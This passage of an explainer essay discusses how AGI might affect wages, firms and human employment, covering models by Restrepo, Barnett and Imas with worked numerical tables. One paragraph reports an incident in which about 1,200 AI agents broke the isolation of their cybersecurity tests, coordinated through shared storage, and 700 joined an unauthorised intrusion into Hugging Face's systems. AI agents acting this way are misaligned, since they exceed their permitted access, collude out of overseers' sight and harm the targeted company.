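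Technologists often reply that compute will become too cheap for any of this to matter. Smith answers that the richer AI makes society, the more people will want from it, so the value of compute's best uses will keep rising without limit. The chip market offers some support for this. Patel noted that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, rents for more than it did three years earlier, even though newer chips are much better and the world has far more compute. Smarter models can do more valuable work on the same chip.

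But the doctor keeps the job only if engineering stays worth $2,000 however much compute goes into it. If firms run out of good engineering projects and the next one is worth only $900, the AI will start seeing patients too. Trammell says of Moore's law that "every 18 months, the value of computation halves", because the world has kept running through its best uses for computing.

Smith never said that good jobs were guaranteed, and when he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he stressed that the argument works only if AI faces a limit that people don't. Compute is such a limit, but energy and land aren't, since people need both to live.

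### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

The best-known argument on the other side compares workers to horses. In 1982 the economist Wassily Leontief wrote that past experience was no longer a reliable guide because machines were taking over the functions of the human nervous system as well as those of muscle (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016). In the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people's role as the most important factor of production would diminish, just as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming (reproduced in Fabius Maximus, 2015).

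Horses survived the machines that came before the internal combustion engine. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833, after the railway opened. But trains needed horses to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine, however, could do nearly everything a horse did, and the American horse population had fallen 70 per cent from its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960.

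The same essay explains why comparative advantage didn't help horses. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough. Each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles, and the value of that freight is the horse's wage. The wage is above zero, but if it is less than the cost of a day's feed and care, the farmer is better off without the horse.

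Tractors made feed cheaper, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. But horses also needed things that tractors didn't make cheap, and Smith names urban land for stables and people's time to look after them. People could end up in the same position if AI made most goods cheap but not the ones they need to stay alive.

Leontief's timing was wrong. American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 and has generally stayed far below that since. His analogy also leaves out that people, unlike horses, can own land and machines, and can vote.

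### Restrepo's two premises

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo works out what wages would be in such an economy. Restrepo is a Yale economist who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. He assumes that AGI exists, meaning that for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can do what a person does, and that total compute keeps growing without limit.

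For each task, the amount of work done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to the task, and α is the compute it takes to match one unit of human labour. If α is 4, four units of compute do the work of one unit of labour. Before AGI, α is infinite for some tasks, because no amount of compute can do them. Afterwards it is finite for all of them, though for some it may be so large that nobody bothers to automate them. Physical work fits the same formula if Q also includes the energy that machines need.

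In *Discussion*, Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian (2025), who discussed the paper at the conference where Restrepo presented it, doubt that α is finite for every task. They give the example of athletes, since people watch sport partly to see human beings struggle. They don't think this damages the theory much, because output can still grow without limit if compute can do enough of the tasks.

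Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which growth depends on, and supplementary work, which can stay fixed in quantity without holding back growth. He counts producing energy, moving goods and advancing science as bottleneck work, and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as supplementary.

### Why machines would not leave half the work to people

In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage suggests that machines and people should specialise. Restrepo's conference slides give the example of machines making all the bread and people making all the wine. The supply of bread would then grow with compute while the supply of wine stayed the same. If wine is a bottleneck, extra bread would become less and less valuable compared with wine. Eventually it would be worth using compute to make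 wine as well, however bad machines were at it.

David Ricardo devised the theory of comparative advantage in the early nineteenth century. His example of two countries and two goods requires only that at least one country specialises. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price, and the small country has to sell at that price. In an economy with abundant compute, people would be in the small country's position, selling their work at relative prices set by machine production.

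A worker's pay depends on how much compute the worker saves. Restrepo defines the compute-equivalent of a skill as the most compute that someone with the skill can save by doing a task in place of a machine. People earn the most by doing the task that saves the most compute, and their wage equals the compute saved multiplied by what a unit of compute can produce elsewhere.

People may keep some supplementary work, but it would pay less than the cost of automating it. If it paid more, a firm would save money by using machines instead.

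### Wages in a two-task economy

For example, suppose output is Y = √(X1·X2), so both tasks are bottlenecks. There is one unit of labour in total, which can do either task. Matching that labour takes one unit of compute at the first task (α = 1) and four at the second (α = 4).

Before AGI, with no compute, people split their time evenly. Output is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, all of which goes to wages.

After AGI, people move to the second task, where they save four units of compute instead of one. The economy can then produce as much as if it had Q + 4 units of compute and no people. Output is highest when half of that goes to each task, which gives X1 = (Q + 4)/2 and X2 = (Q + 4)/8, so output is (Q + 4)/4. Each extra unit of compute therefore adds 0.25 to output, and labour, which is worth four units of compute, earns 1. These formulas hold when Q is at least 4. Below that, people do all of the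 second task.

| Compute (Q) | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before AGI) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 60 | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| 396 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

The wage doubles and then stops rising, while output keeps growing in line with compute. Smith is right that the value of compute doesn't fall to zero, but here it settles at 0.25, so wages can't rise without limit. Wages could keep rising if machines also made discoveries that raised everyone's productivity. In Restrepo's extended model, compute does the science too, and better technology multiplies the contributions of both people and compute. Wages then rise as fast as technology does, though total output rises faster.

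The wage in this example depends only on how uneven the machines' abilities are. If α were 1 for both tasks, people would earn 0.5, the same as before AGI. But if better algorithms cut the two values of α from 1 and 4 to 0.1 and 0.4, the wage would still be 1.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of AI performance on difficult benchmarks fell about five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall at about thirteenfold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If machines could do a day of anyone's work for one cent, nobody would pay you more than a cent for a day's work, but a cent would also buy what now takes a day's work to make. Workers lose when the price of what they sell falls faster than the price of what they buy. Today's benchmarks measure thinking,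 while much of what people buy is food and housing, so people who are paid to think could do badly at first.

### A shrinking share of a growing total

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income goes to zero because compute grows and the number of people doesn't. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers might reach 10^54 in the very long run. Eight billion brains would add at most about 10^28, a negligible share of the total.

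Restrepo puts current computing capacity at about 10^21, or the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If capacity doubled every year, it would match the brains of everyone alive in 16 to 23 years. That estimate may overstate how long people have, because a machine needn't imitate a whole brain to write a report.

Pay needn't fall with the labour share, and in the example it stays at 1. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) makes a similar argument about the United States, where the labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. It estimates that more automation and a lower labour share would raise average wages, although pay could fall in some sectors. Economists disagree about whether the share has fallen. Alex Imas, now director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel that the fall disappears in one analysis with constant accounting rules.

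### A smooth transition or a sudden drop

Restrepo distinguishes two ways of reaching this state, depending on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. If compute is scarce, the algorithms to do the work exist, but there aren't enough machines to do it all. In the two-task economy, wages would stay at 0.5 until there was one unit of compute, rise gradually to 1 as compute increased to four units, and then stay there. Some workers' pay might fall for a while as machines took over some of their tasks, but they would have time to move to other work.

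If algorithms are scarce and compute is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as somebody works out how. Suppose the economy already has 396 units of compute, but machines can do only the first of two tasks. People do all of the second task, output is √(396 × 1) = 19.9, and labour gets half of it, a wage of 9.95. If someone then discovers how machines can do the second task, output rises to 100 and the wage falls to 1.

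Workers who do the last tasks that machines can't do may earn a great deal shortly before machines take over those tasks too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, compares this with the building trades, where workers on American data centres earn an average of about $81,800 a year, 32 per cent more than workers on other sites. Some electricians earn $260,000. Robots that could wire a data centre would remove that premium.

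Restrepo proves that after AGI, workers as a group would earn at least as much as in an economy with no automation. Thompson and colleagues reply that this is the wrong starting point because the real economy is already partly automated. The example supports this objection, since a wage of 1 is twice the wage without machines but only a tenth of the wage just before full automation. Restrepo can answer that the economy could easily compensate everyone, since output rises by about 80 while wages fall by about 9. But the owners of compute would receive the whole gain, and the model includes no mechanism for sharing it.

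### Would compute become abundant?

Thompson and colleagues also doubt the premise that compute will keep growing without limit. General-purpose processors improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018, because chip features are approaching the size of atoms. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic progress in language models was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. But algorithms also have theoretical limits.

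They expect cost to delay automation even where the technology works. One analysis they cite looked at tasks that computer vision could already do, and estimated that employing people would still be cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch AI reports that costs on benchmarks are falling much faster, thirteenfold a year. But answering a benchmark question requires no camera or installation, so the cost of automating a shop floor may well fall more slowly.

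Their other evidence is now out of date. They gave ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, as an example of a domain where more compute had brought little progress. By August 2025 the best AI had scored 16 per cent on it, against an average of 62 per cent for people. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

Restrepo's premise does leave out something important, which is that people will build all this compute only while it is profitable. But this affects when wages become tied to the cost of replacing people more than whether they do.

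### The no-AGI zone and the problem of land

Restrepo's proof that workers gain from AGI uses a thought experiment in which a representative group of workers leaves the AGI economy for a zone without AGI and produces things the old way. In the two-task economy, they would earn 0.5 each, as they did before AGI. If the wage in the AGI economy were below 0.5, moving them to the zone would increase total output. No such move can increase output in a competitive market, so the wage in the AGI economy must be at least 0.5.

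This works because labour and compute are the only scarce inputs, so the workers don't need to take anything with them. They can't keep the wage of 9.95 that they earned under partial automation, because they would have to take the 396 units of compute into the zone. As Restrepo acknowledges, the argument fails if production needs something else that can't be expanded, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it.

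Suppose the two-task economy also needs land, which earns a fifth of all income. There is one unit of land, and output becomes (√(X1·X2))^0.8 × land^0.2.

| Compute (Q) | Output | Wage | Labour share | Land rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before AGI) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 80% | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.35 |
| 60 | 9.19 | 0.46 | 5% | 1.84 |
| 396 | 39.81 | 0.32 | 0.8% | 7.96 |

Wages rise at first because machines free people to do what they are relatively best at. They then fall because a growing amount of machine work shares the same land, so each extra unit of work adds less output. The wage returns to its starting level at 60 units of compute and is 31 per cent below it at 396 units.

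At that point, workers can't do better by moving to a no-AGI zone. Before AGI, they worked with one unit of land and produced 0.57. The same land now rents for 7.96, far more than they could produce on it. The best they could do is rent about half of one per cent of it, which would leave them 0.16 after rent, about half of what the AGI economy pays them.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the same weakness on their podcast, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell says the no-AGI zone assumes that anyone can go into the forest and cut some wood, but a powerful AI might need the wood first. He still gives a 70 per cent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin gives about 80. Benzell raised his figure to 71 per cent after they discussed the paper, so the formal argument hardly changed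 his view.

Restrepo replies that AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy, so these limits might be only weak constraints. Their effect also depends heavily on land's share of income. In this example, where land earns 20 per cent of income, wages fall below their pre-AGI level once the combined work of people and machines has grown 32-fold. If land earned 10 per cent, it would take growth of about a thousandfold, and if it earned 5 per cent, about a millionfold. Land's share may not stay constant, though. If farms, houses and data centres can't easily make do with less land, its share of income will rise as everything else becomes plentiful, and wages will start to fall sooner.

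Better technology can offset the downward pressure that scarce land puts on wages. If land receives a fifth of income, wages hold steady when general productivity grows a fifth as fast as the combined work of people and machines. So whether scarce land lowers wages depends on whether discovery can raise productivity that fast.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett thinks new discoveries will eventually fail to keep wages up. In his January 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he puts the chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to stay alive at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are informed guesses, not model outputs, but they rest on two clear arguments.

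The near-term argument is that wages could fall if AGI expands labour much faster than ordinary capital, such as factories and roads, can grow. Barnett writes output as Y = A·L^a·K^b, where A is technology, L is labour and K is capital, which makes the wage a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. If a is 0.6, and AGI multiplies the effective labour force a thousandfold while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls by 94 per cent. Barnett notes that the supply of chips routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous task. But he also thinks AGI would speed up both construction and invention, so wages might well rise for many years.

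Barnett expects invention to slow in the long run. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so even modest growth can't continue forever. Land and energy would be limited, and as machines multiplied, each worker would add less to output. The world economy worked roughly like this before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth kept pushing wages back down to subsistence.

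At that time, though, wages had a floor. If they fell below what people needed to live on, some people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Machines that could fully replace people would remove this floor. Wages could fall to the cost of running a machine, which may need less energy than a person does for the same work, and workers' deaths would no longer make labour scarcer.

The two-task economy with land shows how this could happen without a dramatic fall in measured wages. At 396 units of compute, the wage buys 31 per cent less of the economy's output than it did before AGI. But rents have risen about 69-fold, so that wage rents only a hundredth as much land as before. Someone who spends most of their pay on food and housing could go hungry even if entertainment and medical advice were almost free. Barnett describes a similar outcome, in which machines bid for farmland until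 a worker can't afford to eat.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people could still earn a living. It shows that both sides gain from trade, but a person's gain could be too small to live on, as the horse's was. Smith accepts that people and AI could end up competing for energy, and notes that agribusiness already takes most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving households short. He replies that chip factories are very hard to build and their cost doubles about every four years, so AI may run out of chips long before it takes everyone's energy. He also argues that governments would step in before people starved. The first reply holds only while chips remain the tighter limit, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at building chip factories. The second relies on government action, so it doesn't show that people could live on their wages.

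### Wages, rent and the income of people who own nothing

Low wages don't by themselves make people poor. In the economy with land and 396 units of compute, output is about 70 times what it was before AGI. Wages come to 0.32, land rent to 7.96, and income from compute to 31.5. Restrepo points out that even if people received nothing from compute, their wages and rents together would still rise, here from 0.57 to 8.28. So when he writes that AGI can't make people "collectively worse off", he is counting the land they own as well as their labour.

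This is a collective result, and individuals would fare very differently depending on whether they owned land. Someone with an average plot would be more than fourteen times richer than before, even without any share in the machines. Someone who rented their home and owned nothing would have only 0.32 to live on, and would have to pay rent to a landowner out of that.

Barnett now expects most people to do well. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that wages will collapse but living standards will soar, because people will live on investments, property and government payments. They wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, whose stated goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They compare the end of wage income to the end of child labour, when machines made families rich enough to do without their children's wages and society decided that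 children should be at school instead. Public social spending in rich countries has also risen steadily, from under 10 per cent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent in the twenty-first. They calculate that if full automation raised American GDP tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

The arithmetic makes it plausible that everyone could live well without wages, but it doesn't show that everyone would. Children who stopped working had parents to support them, and most people have no equivalent. Barnett and colleagues also use the example of Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens receive most of the welfare benefits, including pensions of at least $5,700 a month. In this comparison, humans are the citizens and machines are the migrants. But Qatari citizens are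 rich because the state and its gas belong to them, so the comparison works only for people whose state has a claim on the income from compute.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people who own almost nothing before full automation might live in misery or even starve, but they think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, where most families own at least some assets. Lichtenberg reports an estimate by Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, that 40 per cent of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets. Those people would depend on public payments, and Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource. A landless worker in a poor country with no data centres would compete with the same machines but have a much weaker claim to either.

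## Would firms still need human workers and managers?

Most people work in teams, and a good team can do things none of its members could do alone. An AI that outperforms every individual worker might therefore still do worse than a firm of them. Imas and colleagues, who all work at Google DeepMind, built their model economy of coders and writers to study how long that advantage could last.

### Competence and coordination

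Their model gives every worker, human or AI, some task skills and a separate ability to coordinate. A firm's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills at coding and writing, and it determines how much each worker produces in a firm of a given size. Coordination, c, determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. In a firm of m workers, each one produces

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1).

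The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor is the net loss from coordination, including meetings, details lost in handovers, and subteams drifting towards their own goals. While c is below 1, this loss keeps growing as the firm grows, so output per worker peaks when the firm has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 members. Coders and writers have a c of 0.75, so their best firm size is six people. At 0.95 it would be 34, and at 0.99 it would be 174. Above 1 there is no best size, because a bigger firm always produces more per worker, and a single firm could end up supplying a whole market.

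Copies of one AI all have the same strengths and weaknesses, so they can't make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose an AI has a skill of 4 at both coding and writing. Its competence is 4, while a coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. But a firm of three coders and three writers has a competence of 5, so it produces more than six copies of the AI would, if both groups coordinate equally well. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

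### Why firms hire the weakest worker

The fourteen people in the full economy are six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators have a skill of only 1 at both coding and writing, but their coordination is 0.97. Working alone, a coordinator would earn 0.70 times the cost of running one copy of the AI.

Adding a coordinator to a team of six lowers the team's average competence from 5 to 4.43 but raises its average coordination from 0.75 to 0.78. Two firms of seven produce 182.0 units of output, compared with 165.3 for two firms of six. At a price of 0.30 per unit, the extra output is worth about 5, and each coordinator earns 2.41. The coders and writers each earn 4.15, slightly more than before. An employer who tested everyone individually would have ranked the coordinators last and probably not hired them.

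### Wages as the AI improves

Imas and colleagues then let firms run as many copies of an AI as they like at a cost of 1 each. The firms sell into two markets, one large enough to absorb whatever people produce and a niche that can absorb at most 200 units. Anyone who stays out of the industry gets 0.25, their "outside option".

| AI available | AI's task skills | AI's coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People employed |
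|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.7 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Superhuman at tasks only | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Superhuman at coordination only | 1.7 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | about 13 |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

Minimal AGI is only as good as the average person working alone, and nobody loses their job to it. But firms made up of about seven copies of it can make a unit of output for 0.20, which lowers the price from 0.30. Specialists' pay falls by 30 per cent and coordinators' by 46 per cent.

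When the AI becomes superhuman at tasks but coordinates no better than before, coordinators earn more than specialists. A coordinator's own coding and writing is worth a twelfth of a copy's, or 0.08. The other 0.39 or so of their pay comes from helping very productive copies work together. Coordinators still lose four-fifths of their original pay.

An AI with ordinary skills and coordination above 1 has the opposite effect. One giant AI firm takes over the large market, and about half of the coordinators' work disappears because the AI no longer needs their help.

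At the threshold of superintelligence, a giant AI firm again supplies the large market and both coordinators are out of work. The specialists still have jobs in the niche, which is too small for an AI firm to get the full benefit of its size. A copy there produces about 51 units and a person in a team of six produces about 14, so a specialist is worth hiring at up to 0.27 of a copy's cost. Comparative advantage keeps the specialists employed, but they are only 0.02 better off than if they had stayed at home. If each copy produced about 8 per cent more, their wage would fall below 0.25 and they would leave.

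Imas and colleagues say they don't consider what happens to human employment if superintelligence improves further. That is a large omission, because the specialists' jobs depend on such a small margin and few people expect AI to stop improving at the threshold.

The price of the specialists' output falls along with their pay, so their wage buys about 14 units of it in every row of the table. But that wage buys less and less of anything AI hasn't made cheaper, such as housing.

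### Losing pay or losing jobs

The specialists in the table keep working because they will accept any pay above 0.25. When Imas and colleagues raise this outside option to 1, pay can't fall below 1, so firms employ fewer people instead. How suddenly employment falls depends on whether people work alongside the AI or in separate firms.

In the gradual case, people and AI work in one firm in the niche market. The AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. The firm employs 4.58 specialists when the AI's skill is 3 (the model allows fractions of a person), 2.39 when it is 3.15, and none by about 3.30.

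In the sudden case, the AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. All twelve specialists have jobs at first, and their pay falls from 1.14 to 1. When coordination reaches about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms, every human firm closes, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs. A benchmark of coding or writing would not have predicted this, because the AI's skill at both stayed the same.

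The drop is so sharp partly because all the human firms in the example are identical. Real firms have different costs and customers, so they would close at different times, though perhaps still within a short period if AI improved quickly.

Cheaper computing has much the same effect as a better outside option, because the model depends mainly on the ratio between the two. If the cost of a copy fell from 1 to 0.25 while people could still get only 0.25 elsewhere, human firms would face the same threshold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the drop would take about a year.

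Governments also affect the outside option. Benefits that people lose when they take a job raise it, but a universal income mostly doesn't, because people receive it whether or not they work. So generous unemployment benefits could cause AI's progress to show up as lost jobs instead of very low pay. Many people would reasonably prefer that, but it means employment figures alone can't measure how much AI has reduced the value of work.

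### Where the model is too kind or too harsh

The model includes only one kind of AI. If firms could pair an AI that excels at coding with another that excels at writing, they could combine different strengths as human teams do, and those teams would lose their advantage much sooner. Developers already sell many different AI models, so this assumption probably makes the outlook for workers seem better than it is.

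Other assumptions are too harsh. In the model, firms can rent unlimited AI copies at a constant price, but a shortage of compute would make copies more expensive and raise the wages that people could ask for. Imas and colleagues also list regulation, competition among AI providers and rigid supply contracts as reasons a single giant firm might never appear, and they stress that their numbers aren't forecasts.

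### How well do AI agents work together?

AI-only firms can grow without limit in this model only if the AI's coordination is above 1, and current agents seem to be well below that. Imas and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a team's output grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team would raise its output by about 40 to 60 per cent. The estimate leaves out speed, a large part of what firms would pay a team of agents for.

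One cause is that in many designs every agent has to read what all the others write, so each agent has more to read as the team grows. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes one such design that used almost nine times as much text when it grew from two agents to sixteen, while its accuracy on a research test stayed around 30 per cent. With a different design, the same small model went from 38 per cent with one agent to 65 per cent with sixteen. On software tasks, however, the gains stopped after eight agents.

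*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern: extra agents help at first, but eventually the effort of coordinating them outweighs their contribution. Its title refers to a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. A large team can also be wasteful simply because its members repeat one another. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence.

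Agents do worst when nobody has divided up the work for them. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of agents had to coordinate on open-ended tasks. The hardest tasks required them to gather resources, work through a series of technologies, meet at one place and build something together. Teams earned about 6 per cent of the available score in both easy and hard settings, and larger models did not reliably score higher.

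Practical attempts show the same limits. The software company Cursor had a swarm of agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes the result as a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. AI-run shops, perhaps the nearest thing yet to an AI-only firm, got worse over time unless people built a lot of support around them.

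AI teams also have some of the failings of human teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that agents in groups checked less and ignored problems more often, because responsibility was spread among them. Group discussion didn't reliably help, but naming one safety lead did. A human manager might have helped too, but it isn't obvious that the job requires a human.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that agents can sometimes organise themselves on a large scale, though it was also a serious failure of control. Imas and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during cybersecurity tests, found shared storage and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many of them based on false beliefs about how the tests were graded, and 700 agents joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts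 AI models.

There are good reasons to expect AI agents to get better at coordinating. Copies of a model can pass on their complete working state, while people have to summarise theirs, and the copies have no careers to protect. Researchers are also testing rules borrowed from human institutions. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually specialise.

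Start-ups built around AI already employ 25 per cent fewer people than others founded at the same time, according to research that Imas and colleagues cite. This fits their prediction that firms will be smaller while AI is good at tasks but poor at coordination. But the share of managers in these start-ups is about 15 per cent smaller, which fits less well with the idea that coordinators will be the last to lose out. Perhaps a firm with fewer people needs fewer managers, and the remaining employees manage AI agents without being called managers.

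### Could people fit into an economy run at machine speed?

In the June 2026 interview, Patel suggested to Imas and Trammell that firms would eventually find it hard to integrate people into production, even where people had a comparative advantage. Firms would design whole processes around AI workers that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in "neuralese", internal representations that people can't read.

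Trammell agreed. His point that one slow or unreliable person can spoil the finished product draws on the O-ring theory of production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a product takes ten steps and is worthless if any of them goes wrong. If machines get each step right 99 per cent of the time, the product works about 90 per cent of the time. If a person who is right 90 per cent of the time takes over one step, the product works only 82 per cent of the time. The firm loses 9 per cent of the value of its output and saves the machine time for one step. Unless that machine time is worth more than the loss, the firm would be better off without the person, even if they worked for free.

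This is worse for workers than the usual comparative-advantage examples, in which a slow cook produces fewer meals but doesn't spoil anyone else's work. For now, though, the same reasoning works in people's favor. If an AI could do nine of the ten steps but did them less reliably than a person, a firm might lose money by automating any of them.

Speed matters in a similar way. If machines finish in one hour a job that used to take weeks, waiting a day for a person's approval makes the job take 25 times as long. But the wait matters little if the agents can work on something else in the meantime, as office workers do while waiting for an email. It also matters less when the physical work is slow, since a day's delay for a signature adds little to the several years it takes to build a chip factory.

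Communication may also be less of an obstacle than Patel suggests. An AI that could run a production line could presumably explain in plain language what it needed from a person. That would make it easier to ask people, but the firm would still need a reason to want their answers.

Patel's argument also exposes a weakness in Imas and colleagues' model, which calculates a mixed firm's coordination by averaging its members' scores. A human coordinator who scores 0.97 therefore helps a team of AI copies as much as a team of people. But a coordinator who couldn't follow what the copies were telling one another might help them very little. Human managers would then lose the one stage of the model in which they earn more than specialists.

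People could also stay in firms as workers who take instructions from an AI manager. Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a framework for delegation that covers AI systems assigning tasks to people, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*. Some of these tasks would be busywork meant to keep people from forgetting how to do their jobs. A firm might pay for this practice if it needed competent people in an emergency, but otherwise it would be an expense that competitors could avoid.

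Firms may also keep people for reasons unrelated to how well they work. A client hiring a lawyer is partly paying for a licensed person who will take responsibility for the advice, and a company needs an owner and someone with the power to hire and fire. The response in the interview was that such frictions are transitional, because people have changed how they organise politics many times and more efficient AI-run systems would tend to win out. That may be right over a long enough period. But a law that requires a human signature applies to every firm in the country, so obeying it doesn't put a firm at a disadvantage to domestic rivals.

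## Which work would customers or the law reserve for humans?

A law that requires a human signature keeps a person in the job however good machines become. Customers can do the same by refusing to buy from a machine, and courts and insurers can do it by insisting on having a person to hold responsible. Some roles, such as juror, should perhaps be reserved for people on principle, even if a machine could do them better.

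### Why people might stay scarce

Work is relational if its value depends partly on a human being doing it. In the April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects relational work to keep employing many people, because people stay scarce when machines make other things cheap. The essay's examples include nurses, therapists, teachers, childcare workers, live performers and personal chefs. It opens with Starbucks, which tried to run its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and now hires more baristas per store. The case is only suggestive, since the chief executive also credited ceramic cups and better seats.

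People value human work partly because they want things more when others can't have them. In an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that some of the others would be randomly prevented from buying it. In a later experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Making a print exclusive raised its value by 44 per cent when a person had made the picture but by only 21 per cent when AI had, seemingly because buyers assume that AI can always make another.

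### What customers pay when they know who made it

*Struggle Premium* (2026) reports a survey in which 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human. Experiments with real money are less encouraging for human workers.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran a small market in computer games with 1,025 participants. Producers started from a plain black-and-white game and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, testing the game between rounds. For comparison, an AI model sent the same agent a single instruction without testing the game. Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. If a randomly drawn price was below that maximum, they paid the drawn price, so they had no reason to misstate their maximum.

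Buyers offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for those of amateur designers. Game developers, graphic designers and other professionals also did worse than the AI. Telling buyers who had designed each game did not detectably change the AI's lead, which was 6.8 cents without this information and 6.0 cents with it. The amateurs had expected to beat the AI by 9 cents and the professionals by 17, but they changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea.

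But AI wrote the code for every game, so buyers were choosing between a person working with AI and AI alone. Buyers never met the designers, and anyone can copy a game file, so the games had little of the exclusivity that raised bids for the prints. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their results extend to markets dominated by stars, such as music and books.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested the effect of an AI label alone. They gave 654 people the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written, and let half of them believe that an acclaimed author had written it. Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it lower, especially for authenticity and literary merit. Yet to read the ending, they offered almost exactly as much of their 50-cent bonus as the other group, and almost as many minutes of typing work. Even among the 37 per cent who said they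 valued human writing more, the label made no significant difference to what they offered.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 people consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped. The researchers tried several ways to remove this penalty, and none worked. Customers do seem to prefer human authors, but not enough to pay much more for them.

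Customers who prefer human-made work often can't act on that preference, because nobody tells them who made what. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. The median score was 60 per cent. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 77 per cent of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made 55 per cent of the time. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent chose a favourite that AI had made. An artist who wants to charge extra for human-made work therefore needs trustworthy labels, and probably needs buyers to compare the work with AI art. Columbia Business School reports that people valued human-made art more highly when AI art was part of the comparison, but not when nobody had mentioned AI.

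### Advice and comfort

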